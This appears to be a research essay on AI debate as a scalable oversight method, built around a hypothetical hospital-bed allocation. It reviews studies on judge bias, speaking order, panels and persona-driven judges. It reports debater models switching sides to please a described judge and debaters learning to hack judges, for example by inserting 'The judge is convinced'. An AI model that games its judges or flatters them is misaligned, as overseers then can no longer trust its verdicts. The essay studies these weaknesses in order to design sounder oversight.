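Most experimenters assign the answers that debaters defend. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), copies of one Google model, Gemini Pro 1.5, debated questions from nine sets with answer keys. The judges were models of equal or lesser ability. One copy argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, regardless of which answer it would have given if asked.

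They also looked at open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it would give if asked directly, and its opponent argues for the other. They reused debates they had already run, treating the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own as the protagonist. The model's own answer was correct for 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without a text and 71% of questions with images. They compared open debate with consultancy in which a single model argues for its own answer. Judges agreed with the protagonist less often than with the consultant. When the model's answer was wrong, judges were much better at rejecting it in a debate, but when it was right they did somewhat worse.

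On questions with an answer key, letting a debater choose its side reasonably imitates how a model would behave in use, and researchers can check how good its choices are. Nobody can check the choice when the question is which patient should get a hospital bed. If the protagonist chooses the patient likelier to survive, that answer gets a debater that would have given it anyway, while the patient who arrived first gets a debater that has to argue that side whatever its own view.

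*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a later variant in which the second debater, the critic, also decides whether to disagree. This suits maths problems, because two models that agree are probably right. But if both models agree that the bed should go to someone else, nobody argues for the patient who arrived first.

Another option is for both models to argue both answers. In *Arguing for the truth*, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet debated each question twice, swapping roles the second time. A designer can also use one model on both sides. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) had two copies of a model try to persuade a third, neutral copy. The two copies are equally skilful, but they also share any bias. If the model favours one answer, one copy argues for that answer and the other against it in every run, so swapping the copies changes nothing.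 This matters if a model argues better for an answer it would itself give.

### Debates on 145 value questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on 300 questions without an answer key: 200 everyday moral choices, 50 dilemmas from cognitive science papers and 50 contested opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

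To measure the debaters' prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues asked each model each question five times, requiring a clear position in at most 50 words. They counted the most frequent answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which at least one of the four models changed its answer, which left 145. "Belief" here means a stable answer, and the researchers call the method relatively weak.

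The filter also tends to keep easy questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe and whether to make fun of a shopper who can't reach the top shelf. A real dilemma like the one about the bed could easily have been among the 155 it removed.

Next they described the judge to a model and asked which answer it would like to defend. They wrote the description to clash with the model's belief. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, faced a vindictive judge with a taste for vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge was described as favouring, and switched far less when they got no description (p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). The two OpenAI models switched more in debate, and Claude and Gemini switched more in consultancy, where they had no opponent. If this is typical, a debater that chooses its side in an open debate on a value question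 will often defend the answer the judge already favours.

The debates used two formats. In the sequential format, the opening model chose its answer, the other model argued the opposite answer, and the second speaker could reply to the first within each round. The models then debated again with the other model opening and choosing. In the simultaneous format, each model argued both answers, neither saw the other's current speech, and the judge read every debate in both orders. Both formats had twelve debates per question, each with three speeches of about 200 words per side.

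#### The second speaker won more often

Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. If position made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and luck would stop being a good explanation at about 163 wins (56%). In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more than that. The exception was o3 against Gemini, where o3 won 76% of the debates. This is still consistent with an advantage for the second speaker, because each model spoke second in half of the debates, so a model that won every debate would give the second speaker exactly 50%.

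The second speaker probably does have an advantage, likely because it gets an extra chance to reply and nobody answers its last speech. But some of the advantage Carro and colleagues measured could come from the answer it defended. The opener always defended the answer it had chosen, and openers often chose an answer against their own belief to please a fictional judge they had read about. This often left the second speaker with the more conventional answer, which the actual judge may well have preferred from the start, since Carro and colleagues gave it no character and told it to be objective. They list the effect of choosing a side on win rates as an open question.

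#### Models argued more persuasively for their own answers

Carro and colleagues converted wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a model rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time.

| Debater | Rating, sequential | Rating, simultaneous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | +107.6 | +110.7 |
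| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.0 | +12.9 |
| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 |

Each model then got two ratings, one from the debates where it argued for its own belief and one from the rest. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own belief, in both simultaneous and sequential debates, though the gap in the sequential debates was small for o3 and Gemini. Claude did about as well as o3 when each defended its own belief, but fell well behind overall because it did so much worse when it didn't.

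Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A model that argues against its belief is in a sense lying, and it loses more often. But in their data, it is hard to separate the effect of a debater's belief from the effect of the answer it defends. For each question, the judge gave the same answer in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. If the four debaters mostly agreed with one another and with the judge, then a debater arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for what the judge already thought. Debates between two models with opposite beliefs would separate the two effects, since each model could argue for its own belief in the same debate.

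#### The losing arguments got better marks

Finally, Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). When it had to choose the less attacking argument, it picked the one against the model's belief 46.4% of the time, so models were slightly more combative when they argued against their own view.

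The models therefore won less often with arguments that a different judge rated as better. Carro and colleagues suggest that, at least in people, lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, but they doubt whether this applies to AI. Whatever the reason, the result affects how a hospital should word the judge's instruction, because "pick the better-argued side" and "pick the right answer" may favour different patients.

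### Does it help to speak first or last?

Kenton and colleagues also compared sequential with simultaneous debate, found no significant difference in how often the judge was right, and concluded that the asymmetry is unimportant. But the first and second speakers defended the right answer equally often, so an advantage from speaking second would help the right answer in half the debates and hurt it in the other half. Average accuracy could stay the same even if that advantage were large and many individual verdicts depended on the order.

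Human judges, by contrast, seem to favor the first speaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and pick the culprit. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Readers chose correctly 63% of the time when the debater with the true answer spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 59% of the time even when it was wrong.

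This evidence is weaker than it looks because Liu and colleagues used only four stories and fixed the speaking order within each. The true side opened in two stories, which may just have been easier, and the false side opened in the other two.

Other results also leave it unclear which speaking position has the advantage. In *When Order Matters* (2026), AI agents took turns discussing a question and pooled their answers without a judge, and a strong agent had more influence when it went first. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports significant position bias in eight models that judged legal disputes, and changes in the result beyond what a steady preference for one position would produce. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), speaking order affected debates more when GPT-4o was the judge than when a smaller model was.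 The effect of order seems to depend on the judge and the format, so a designer can't correct it with one fixed rule, such as allowing the first speaker 50 extra words.

A designer can measure the effect of speaking order. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* gives the rule of thumb that a debate is probably far from tracking truth if its outcome changes a lot when the order is reversed. Suppose the judge puts a claim's probability at 0.4 when one debater speaks last and at 0.7 when the other does. Whatever the true value is, at least one of the two debates is off by 0.15 or more. In the bed example there is no true value, but a gap of 0.3 would still show how much the order contributed.

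According to the same work, order is not a direct concern, because designers can randomise it. Kenton and colleagues also think randomising is enough. Their judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than in other formats, but judging every question in both orders didn't improve average accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also report that an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues always listed the correct answer first in its single-order runs, which would inflate the accuracy of any judge that favoured the first answer.

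Randomising the order is fine for a researcher who averages over a thousand questions, but the hospital has only one bed. Tossing a coin for the order gives both patients the same chance beforehand, which is a kind of consistency. But the coin may then decide who gets the bed, and the hospital could have done that without a debate.

For a single case, it is better to run both orders and see whether the verdicts agree. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) gives some idea of what disagreement means, though its AI judges compared two ordinary responses rather than debates. When the verdict survived an order swap, it matched the reference answer 60–69% of the time, depending on the judge. When the verdict flipped, the original verdict matched only 47–51% of the time, which is no better than chance, so a verdict that flips should probably count as no verdict.

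### What a side swap and an order swap each cancel

Suppose two models, A and B, debate the bed many times. A is the better debater, and the judge leans towards whoever speaks second. The table shows how often "likelier to survive" wins. (I.e. the other answer wins the rest. The numbers are made up.)

| | Its debater speaks first | Its debater speaks second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A argues for it | 64% | 80% |
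| Model B argues for it | 40% | 56% |

The numbers come from three assumptions. The answer wins 60% of the time when everything else is even. Having A argue for it adds 12 percentage points, and having B argue for it subtracts 12. Speaking second adds 8 points, and speaking first subtracts 8.

A hospital that ran only the top right cell would think that survival wins 80% of the time. Swapping the order adds the top left cell and lowers the average to 72%. This removes the effect of order but leaves A's 12 points. Swapping sides while keeping survival in the second slot adds the bottom right cell instead, for an average of 68%, which still includes the 8 points from speaking second but not the effect of A's skill. The average of all four cells is 60%.

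Two runs can be enough if A always speaks second and the debaters exchange only their answers. In one run A argues for survival and speaks second (80%), and in the other B argues for survival and speaks first (40%), for an average of 60%. This still works if A is especially good at using the last word, because that skill helps survival in one run and hurts it in the other (for example, 88% and 32%, which also average 60%). The two-run average is skewed if the skill depends on the answer. If A uses the last word especially well only when it argues for survival, the 80% becomes 88% and the 40% stays the same. These two runs then average 64%, while the two runs in which B speaks second still average 60%, so all four average 62%.

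In sequential debate, an order swap requires the models to debate again with the other one opening. Reversing the same speeches wouldn't work, because the second speaker's replies would come before the speeches they reply to. Carro and colleagues ran such swaps in 2025, but because the opener also chose its answer, each pair of runs fills only part of the table. If the models choose opposite answers, each keeps its own and only the order changes, which fills one row. If both choose survival, the opener always argues for it, which fills the left column.

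Carro, Mester and colleagues avoided sequential debate in their next experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), because of the second-speaker result. They put the same model on both sides, used simultaneous speeches and swapped the order in which the arguments appeared. This seems to be the best way to treat the debaters alike, though it can't remove the advantage a debater has when arguing for what it believes.

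#### What the remaining 60% means

Across all four cells, survival still wins 60% of the time. On questions with an answer key, researchers could check whether the answers that keep winning are right, but they can't do that here. Survival might win because it is right, because "this saves a life" is easier to argue in 200 words than respecting the queue, or because the judge agreed with it before reading anything. Researchers can't use the swaps to tell these explanations apart, because the answer is the same in all four cells.

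Carro and colleagues knew that some answers are easier to defend, so they made each model argue both answers in the simultaneous debates. This makes the comparison between the models fair, but it doesn't make the comparison between the answers any fairer, and that is the comparison the families care about.

A hospital could also ask the judge for a verdict before the debate and compare it with the final one. That would show how much the debate changed the judge's view, but nothing in the record of the debate would show whether the change was in the right direction.

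### How debating competitions handle sides

Competitive debaters have had this problem for much longer. In Public Forum, an American school format, the winner of a coin toss chooses either a side or a speaking position, and the loser makes the other choice. In Lincoln-Douglas, another American format, the affirmative speaks first and last, and the negative gets longer speeches in between, so each side has thirteen minutes in total. Tournaments commonly have competitors alternate sides during the preliminary rounds.

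A sequential AI debate could easily copy the Lincoln-Douglas arrangement by giving the opener a short final reply. I don't know whether this would cancel the second speaker's advantage or just give the opener an advantage instead. Running the same debates with the speaking order swapped would show which.

Being assigned a side at random seems to shift debaters' views toward that side. *Self-Persuasion* studied two international competitions that assigned sides at random shortly before each debate. Once debaters knew their side, they became more likely to believe facts that helped it, more confident in its strength and more willing to donate to charities that matched it. So a person who has to argue against her own view may soon stop holding it. Carro and colleagues measured their models' beliefs before the debates. If those beliefs then shifted in a similar way, it would be less clear which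 models were arguing for their beliefs and which against.

A big tournament also produces a statistic much like the 60%. Many rooms debate the same motion, and organisers can count how many rooms each side won. Teams get their sides at random, so differences in skill roughly even out, and any remaining imbalance comes from the motion and the judges. These counts are noisy. Even with a perfectly balanced motion, one side or the other wins at least 12 of 20 rooms about half the time. Distinguishing a true 60% from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 200 debates, which is a lot for a tournament but not for two AI models.

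When one side of a motion wins far more debates, debaters complain that the motion was unbalanced rather than conclude that the winning side was right. Someone who trains a model on debate verdicts treats the winning side as right, because the answer that wins 60% of the time earns more reward. This makes sense for a maths problem, but on the question about the bed, the debaters' interpretation seems at least as reasonable.

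### Like cases and the same case twice

Leventhal's rule also covers consistency over time. If the hospital is down to its last bed again in June, and the case differs from March's only in the patients' names, it should reach the same answer. Anyone with access to the models can check this by rerunning the debate.

The simplest test is to give the same judge the same material again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports such a test on ordinary pairs of AI responses, with two AI judges, 80 prompts and ten runs each. The average flip rate was between 2.9% and 7.6%, and 76% to 92.5% of the items got the same verdict all ten times. The remaining items had a flip rate of 32% to 39%. The low average is therefore little reassurance about the bed, which is probably one of the close questions.

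For actual debates on value questions, the best figures again come from Carro and colleagues in 2025. They measured how often the judge picked the same answer to a question when the debaters and their arguments varied. Agreement was 85.9% in sequential debates, 84.5% in simultaneous debates and 77.7% in consultancy. With 12, 24 and 8 verdicts per question, a judge choosing at random would score about 61%, 58% and 64% respectively. These scores are above the 50% minimum because one answer nearly always gets more verdicts by chance. The judge's agreement was well above chance in debates, and less so in consultancy.

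These figures are probably too high for hard questions, since Carro and colleagues had already removed every question on which any of the four debater models changed its own answer when the question was reworded. That removed 155 of the 300 questions, or 52%. If debate verdicts are nearly as sensitive to wording, whoever words the question has a great deal of influence over the outcome. Carro and colleagues tested only the models' own answers this way, not the verdicts, but it would take little effort to do the same with debates.

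High agreement isn't always a good sign, because a judge who ignored the debaters and always voted for survival would score 100%. Carro and colleagues think their judge's prior beliefs contributed substantially to its consistency. A hospital that wants to know whether the speeches matter should therefore also change something that ought to affect the verdict, such as the gap between the two patients' chances, and check that the verdict sometimes changes.

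Another way to test whether a judge treats like cases alike is to see whether the judge applies what they learn from one debate to a related question. In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had people read a debate about one claim, such as what US policy on supersonic aircraft was in the 1970s, and then asked some of them about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% on the debated claim (p = .028) and from 50.6% to 58.4% on the related claim. They describe the second rise as the benefit carrying over, but its p-value was 1.0, so the data are no evidence that it did. These claims had correct answers. For value questions, the equivalent would be to debate the bed in March, then ask the same judge about a last ventilator or a last organ and see whether the judge still gives weight to the reason that won that debate.

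## How should the judge be chosen, and can bias be kept out?

A judge who always gives the last hospital bed to the patient more likely to survive is consistent, but she may have made up her mind before the debate began. Leventhal's bias suppression rule addresses this problem by excluding judges who stand to gain from the verdict or who hold blindly to a preconception.

A hospital can usually find out whether a judge stands to gain. Preconceptions are harder to deal with, especially on a value question. A good debate should correct a judge who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed. But nobody can disprove the view that hospitals should save as many lives as they can, which many thoughtful people share. If the hospital turned away everyone with an opinion about the bed, it would have to rely on people who had never thought about the question.

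It makes more sense to turn away people whom no argument could persuade. The hospital could look for them by showing each candidate several versions of the debate, in which the gap between the two patients' chances of survival shrinks from forty percentage points to one. Someone who picks the likelier survivor every time may be ignoring the debate, or may be applying a principle he could defend, so the hospital would also have to ask for his reasons.

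A judge with no stake in the outcome and no prior opinion can still favour the debater who speaks first, speaks longer, or uses grander medical vocabulary. Leventhal's rule doesn't mention this kind of bias, which may matter more in AI debate than a stake or a prior opinion, because debaters can learn to exploit it.

### Who picks the judge

Researchers who run AI debates usually pick the judge themselves, and they often pick a single model. A developer that trained a system on debate verdicts would probably do the same. Because the developer built both debaters, it has no reason to favor either one, but it may favor a particular answer. If it sells the system to hospitals, it has some reason to prefer the answer that hospital managers like.

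American courts give the parties a say in choosing the jury. During this process, called voir dire, lawyers question prospective jurors and can have some removed, though the Supreme Court ruled in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) that they may not remove people because of their race. Some litigants also hire consultants, who can charge tens of thousands of dollars, to tell them which jurors to remove.

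Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, tested how well jury consultants predict verdicts. They gave 410 mock jurors a questionnaire about their background and attitudes, then a summary of a wrongful-dismissal case to decide. Three consultants saw only the questionnaires and the case materials, and guessed which side each juror would take. For the 137 jurors in the test set, the consultants' majority guess was right 69.3% of the time. A standard statistical model that had learned from the other 273 jurors was right 81.8% of the time. The published error rates imply that always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 57% of the time. So the verdicts were partly predictable before the jurors knew anything about the case, and whoever picks the jurors can use that to get a balanced jury or one that favors a particular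 side.

A model judge is much easier to predict. A developer with ten candidate models can run each on the bed debate a hundred times and see which ones favour survival before choosing a judge.

American school debate relies more on disclosure. Judges publish "paradigms", short statements of how they judge and sometimes of what they believe. According to *Can you still have a debate in high school debate?*, a podcast episode from the free-speech organisation FIRE, these include remarks like "I will listen to conservative-leaning arguments, but be careful". Many tournaments also let teams rank the judges beforehand and strike a few, then try to assign each round a judge whom both teams ranked about equally.

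Strikes remove the most one-sided judges, but they don't correct a pool that leans one way. Suppose a hospital has seven possible judges, and their chances of siding with survival in an evenly argued debate are 30%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Each family strikes the two judges it likes least, which leaves the ones at 60%, 70% and 70%. The average chance goes from 64% to 67%, so the family of the patient who arrived first is no better off on average.

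Giving the strikes to the debaters would be a mistake, because a debater trained to win would strike the judges it found hardest to persuade, who may be the most careful. The families have a better claim, but they would need to know something about the judges. If a judge is a model, the hospital could show the families the model's verdicts in earlier debates, which is more than most litigants know about a juror.

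### Judges who already believe something

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested whether debate works on judges with strong opinions. Salman Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people for their views on COVID-19 and chose 68 of them, half with mainstream views and half sceptics. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease, drawn from a set of 121. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both cited sources, and the judge could question either of them over three rounds. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each one.

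| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap exists because consultancy made them less accurate. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer gave in 60% of the time when a lone consultant argued for the wrong one. Sceptics gave in 39% of the time, so their distrust may have protected them.

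The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, so the opinions Rahman and colleagues selected for hardly affected how well people judged particular claims. This makes the experiment a weaker test of bias than it first appears. How confident judges were in a specific answer seems to have mattered more. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers judges held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with strong confidence. A hospital screening judges might therefore learn more by asking how sure they are about this bed than by asking about their politics.

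Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that human judges' accuracy varied less in debate than in consultancy. If that holds more widely, the choice of human judge matters less in debate.

Model judges are different because whoever runs them can write their opinions for them. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues put a general belief about a topic, either true or false, into the judge's system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before anything else). They also told the judge to revise the belief if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged specific claims to which the belief was relevant. With the true belief, its accuracy was 91.4% before the debate and 93.4% after it. With the false belief, it was 13.1% before and 8.1% after. Some other judges did better, but the largest improvement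 from a false belief was Gemini 2.5 Pro's, from 3.5% to 20.2%.

A model that follows an instruction to believe something may only be playing a part, but that makes little difference to the families. If the judge's prompt described it as a doctor who puts saving lives first, it would probably decide most cases in favor of survival, and nobody could tell why from the debate transcript.

Without planted beliefs, the results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been chance (p = .068). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would give. Carro and colleagues think the stronger models already knew many of the facts and had little to gain.

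Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about giving model judges a persona. In their second study, judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for judges without a persona. The models in Carro's experiments may have been given stronger beliefs.

### Judges who respond to style

Liu and colleagues tested the third kind of bias with the detective-story debates. They had a model rewrite one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of four devices, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The devices were anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear first; professional-sounding jargon that added nothing; fallacies such as false dilemmas and straw men; and length, which came from added words and an extra supporting reason. For each story, the side accusing the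 real culprit used the device in some versions, and the other side used it in others. With one plain debate for each of the four stories, this came to 68 debates.

Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using a device (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between a side's win rate when it uses a device and when its opponent does, which is about 17 points. A side that would win half the time in a plain debate would win roughly 59% of the time with the device and 41% when its opponent had it.

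None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect alone. Length moved verdicts by 11.1 points, anchoring by 9.2, jargon by 7.2 and fallacies by 7.1. Fewer than a quarter of the participants saw each device, so the uncertainty on each estimate is about 11 points either way. All four effects were in the same direction, and the data give no reason to think one device works better than another. The experiment supports the claim that such devices work as a group, but not that any particular one, such as length, does.

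The effect may also be larger than it would be with devices picked at random, because Liu and colleagues first tried every debate on six model judges and kept only those in which the device persuaded at least one judge and put off none. But a trained debater would have far more chances than they did to find what works.

Of the people who read a manipulated debate, 30% could say which side was using a device. They picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Maybe noticing a device protects people from it. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, so some people may have voted against a side first and then decided that it must have been the biased one. The same problem affects the finding that readers who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. That finding suggests giving judges a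 checklist that directs them to the evidence, as Liu and colleagues propose, but nobody has tested one in these debates.

The readers had no stake in a fictional crime and no earlier opinion about the suspects, so they would all have met Leventhal's rule as he wrote it. Replacing them with other people wouldn't help much, since most people respond to style.

Model judges also tend to favor a response because it comes first or last. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested model judges on pairs of responses, then on the same pairs in reverse order. Reversing the order changed 32% of the smallest model's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the verdicts from each of several larger, recently released models.

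Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used a stricter measure, which subtracts the verdicts that change when the judge rereads the same text. By this measure, two judges from 2024 flipped 37 and 21 verdicts per hundred, while none of five language models from 2026 flipped more than six. Order bias has almost disappeared from the newest language models, but all eight decision models tested had it. Decision models are a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. One of the least affected flipped 8 verdicts per hundred, and the worst flipped 24.

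Every prompt in that experiment told the judge to ignore the order, but the decision models still changed their answers when the order changed. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities cancels this bias by construction, and although it doubles the cost, the cost is very small.

Emotional language was a bigger problem. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and the newest language models also did worse. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. If tone explains much of it, a debater could lose the patient the bed by describing her frightened children.

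The judges in both experiments compared ordinary responses rather than debates. Order bias may be stronger in debates, as it was for Kenton's judges.

### What a panel can add

An obvious remedy is to have several judges vote. Carro and colleagues tried this with 507 people across five conditions. In the main condition, each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

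Debate raised single judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Carro and colleagues then grouped the individual answers and counted votes. The accuracy of a simple majority vote rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of these results.

The people whose votes went into the panels were right 61.3% of the time individually. Simple voting added about one point to that and weighted voting about four. Weighted voting beat a single judge by almost eight points, but that comparison is unfair because some of the votes came from people in another condition, who were already 63.0% accurate after reading the debate. The percentages also imply that there were only 72 panels, so weighted voting got just two more panels right than simple voting. Letting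 people discuss the debate afterward made no difference (63.0% accuracy before the discussion and 62.2% after).

Theory would lead one to hope for more. Suppose n judges vote, n is odd, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. For three judges this is 3p² − 2p³. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the panel is right 3 × 0.36 − 2 × 0.216 = 64.8% of the time. Seven such judges are right 71.0% of the time. This result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and it is the main reason to expect a panel to beat its members.

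The trouble is the assumption of independence. Some questions are hard for every judge, and then a panel makes the same mistake seven times. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues let the chance of a correct verdict, q, vary from question to question around its average p. The correlation ρ measures how much it varies. At ρ = 0 every question is equally hard, and at ρ = 1 the judges are either all right or all wrong. They assume that q follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. A panel of three is then right with probability 3E[q²] − 2E[q³], where E means the average over questions and

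E[q²] = p² + ρp(1 − p), E[q³] = E[q²] · (ps + 2)/(s + 2).

With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.7, E[q²] is 0.528 and E[q³] is 0.491, so the panel is right 60.3% of the time instead of 64.8%. The table gives the same calculation for seven judges and for a higher correlation.

| Judges | Independent errors | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 60.4% | 60.0% |

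These correlations are realistic. When Yang and colleagues asked one model the same question several times and combined its answers by vote, the correlation between votes was 0.66 to 0.71 for one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 for another. When they assumed the votes were independent, their predictions of the panels' accuracy were off by 8 or 9 points at the median. Correcting for the correlation reduced the median error to less than one point. In one case, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

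Five answers from the same model are hardly independent judgments. Yang and colleagues also tried panels of models from different companies, which ought to help, but these too did worse than independence would predict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took the errors about which a decision model called Jev was most confident and checked how language models from three other companies had judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The companies' more expensive models also repeated the errors. "Errors" here means disagreements with human raters, and some may come from rating conventions that nobody told the judges about, but that wouldn't make the models any more independent of one another.

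A shared bias is worse than a shared lack of knowledge, because a vote can amplify it. If seven judges are each right 55% of the time and, apart from any shared bias, their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 61% of the time. If the debater with the wrong answer then uses one of Liu's devices and each judge's accuracy falls by 8.6 points, to 46.4%, the panel's accuracy falls by about 19 points, to 42%.

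### Would a diverse panel stop judge hacking?

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors, and debaters learn it in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model began inserting remarks such as "The judge is convinced", and weaker judges were less robust. Carro and colleagues report that Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

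If a trick works on any one judge 30% of the time, and the judges respond independently, it fools a majority of three judges 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13% of the time. But if it works on each judge 60% of the time, those figures rise to 65% and 71%, so a panel makes it easier for the debater to win with the trick. The argument for a panel therefore depends on tricks working on fewer than half the judges, and on different judges falling for different tricks.

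The tests by Lukassen and colleagues show how often that is true for the eight decision models. Each of the twelve tests covered one kind of irrelevant change. Five of the changes biased at most one model, and a vote would probably outweigh those biases. Putting famous model names on the answers biased three models, claiming that most people preferred one answer biased five, and both emotional tone and order biased all eight. A panel of these models would therefore protect against some tricks but do little against others, and a debater trained against it would learn to use the tricks that still work.

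The models also tended to change their verdicts on the same items. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how easily each prompt flipped a verdict, separately for decision models and for 2026 language models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.95.

Carro and colleagues tested diversity more directly, with panels of three or seven model judges who discussed a debate after reading it. In diverse panels of seven, the judges had different personas and came from a pool of five models. The accuracy of these panels rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while that of panels made up of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Larger panels were no more accurate than smaller ones under any method of reaching a verdict.

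In the panels of copies, discussion mostly meant giving in to the majority. With three judges, 25.1% of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority, and requiring a unanimous verdict raised the minority's rate to 53.8%. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). In the diverse panels of three the reverse was true, with 18.7% giving up a correct answer and 25.8% a wrong one.

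This is some support for diversity, but it doesn't test whether diversity stops judge hacking, because the debaters argued assigned answers and weren't trained to exploit the judges. The diverse panels differed in both model and persona, so either could explain the improvement. Carro and colleagues didn't try voting with diverse panels, though voting had done better than a forced consensus. They also gave half of the panels a majority that believed something false, which kept average accuracy close to 50% whatever the panel did.

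On a value question the formula for majorities still works, but p means something else. There is no correct verdict on the bed, so p becomes the share of possible judges who would side with survival after reading the debate. If 60% of them would, a panel of three drawn at random chooses survival 65% of the time and a panel of seven 71%. A larger panel gives a more reliable reading of what the pool thinks. If the pool consists of intensive-care doctors, or of models that one company trained, then the panel reports the opinion of those doctors or those models more and more precisely. (Whether a panel should also represent the people affected is a separate matter.)

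Disagreement on a panel is also hard to interpret. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel of AI judges scored 60 debates between models and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers treated this as poor reliability and gave the verdicts little weight. On a question about the bed, a split panel might mean that the judges are unreliable, or that reasonable judges can disagree on the question. Rerunning each judge would help, because a judge whose verdict changes between runs is unreliable, while one whose verdict stays the same probably just disagrees with the others.

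### Which safeguards remove bias, and which move it

| Safeguard | Effect on bias | Who can still tilt the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excluding judges who gain from the verdict | removes the self-interest that anyone can find | whoever decides what counts as a gain |
| Judging simultaneous speeches in both orders | cancels order bias | nobody, at least through the order |
| Deleting model names and claims about what most people think | removes those cues | whoever edits the transcript |
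| Telling the judge to ignore order or style | unreliable | the debaters |
| Asking one model several times | reduces random variation only | whoever picked the model |
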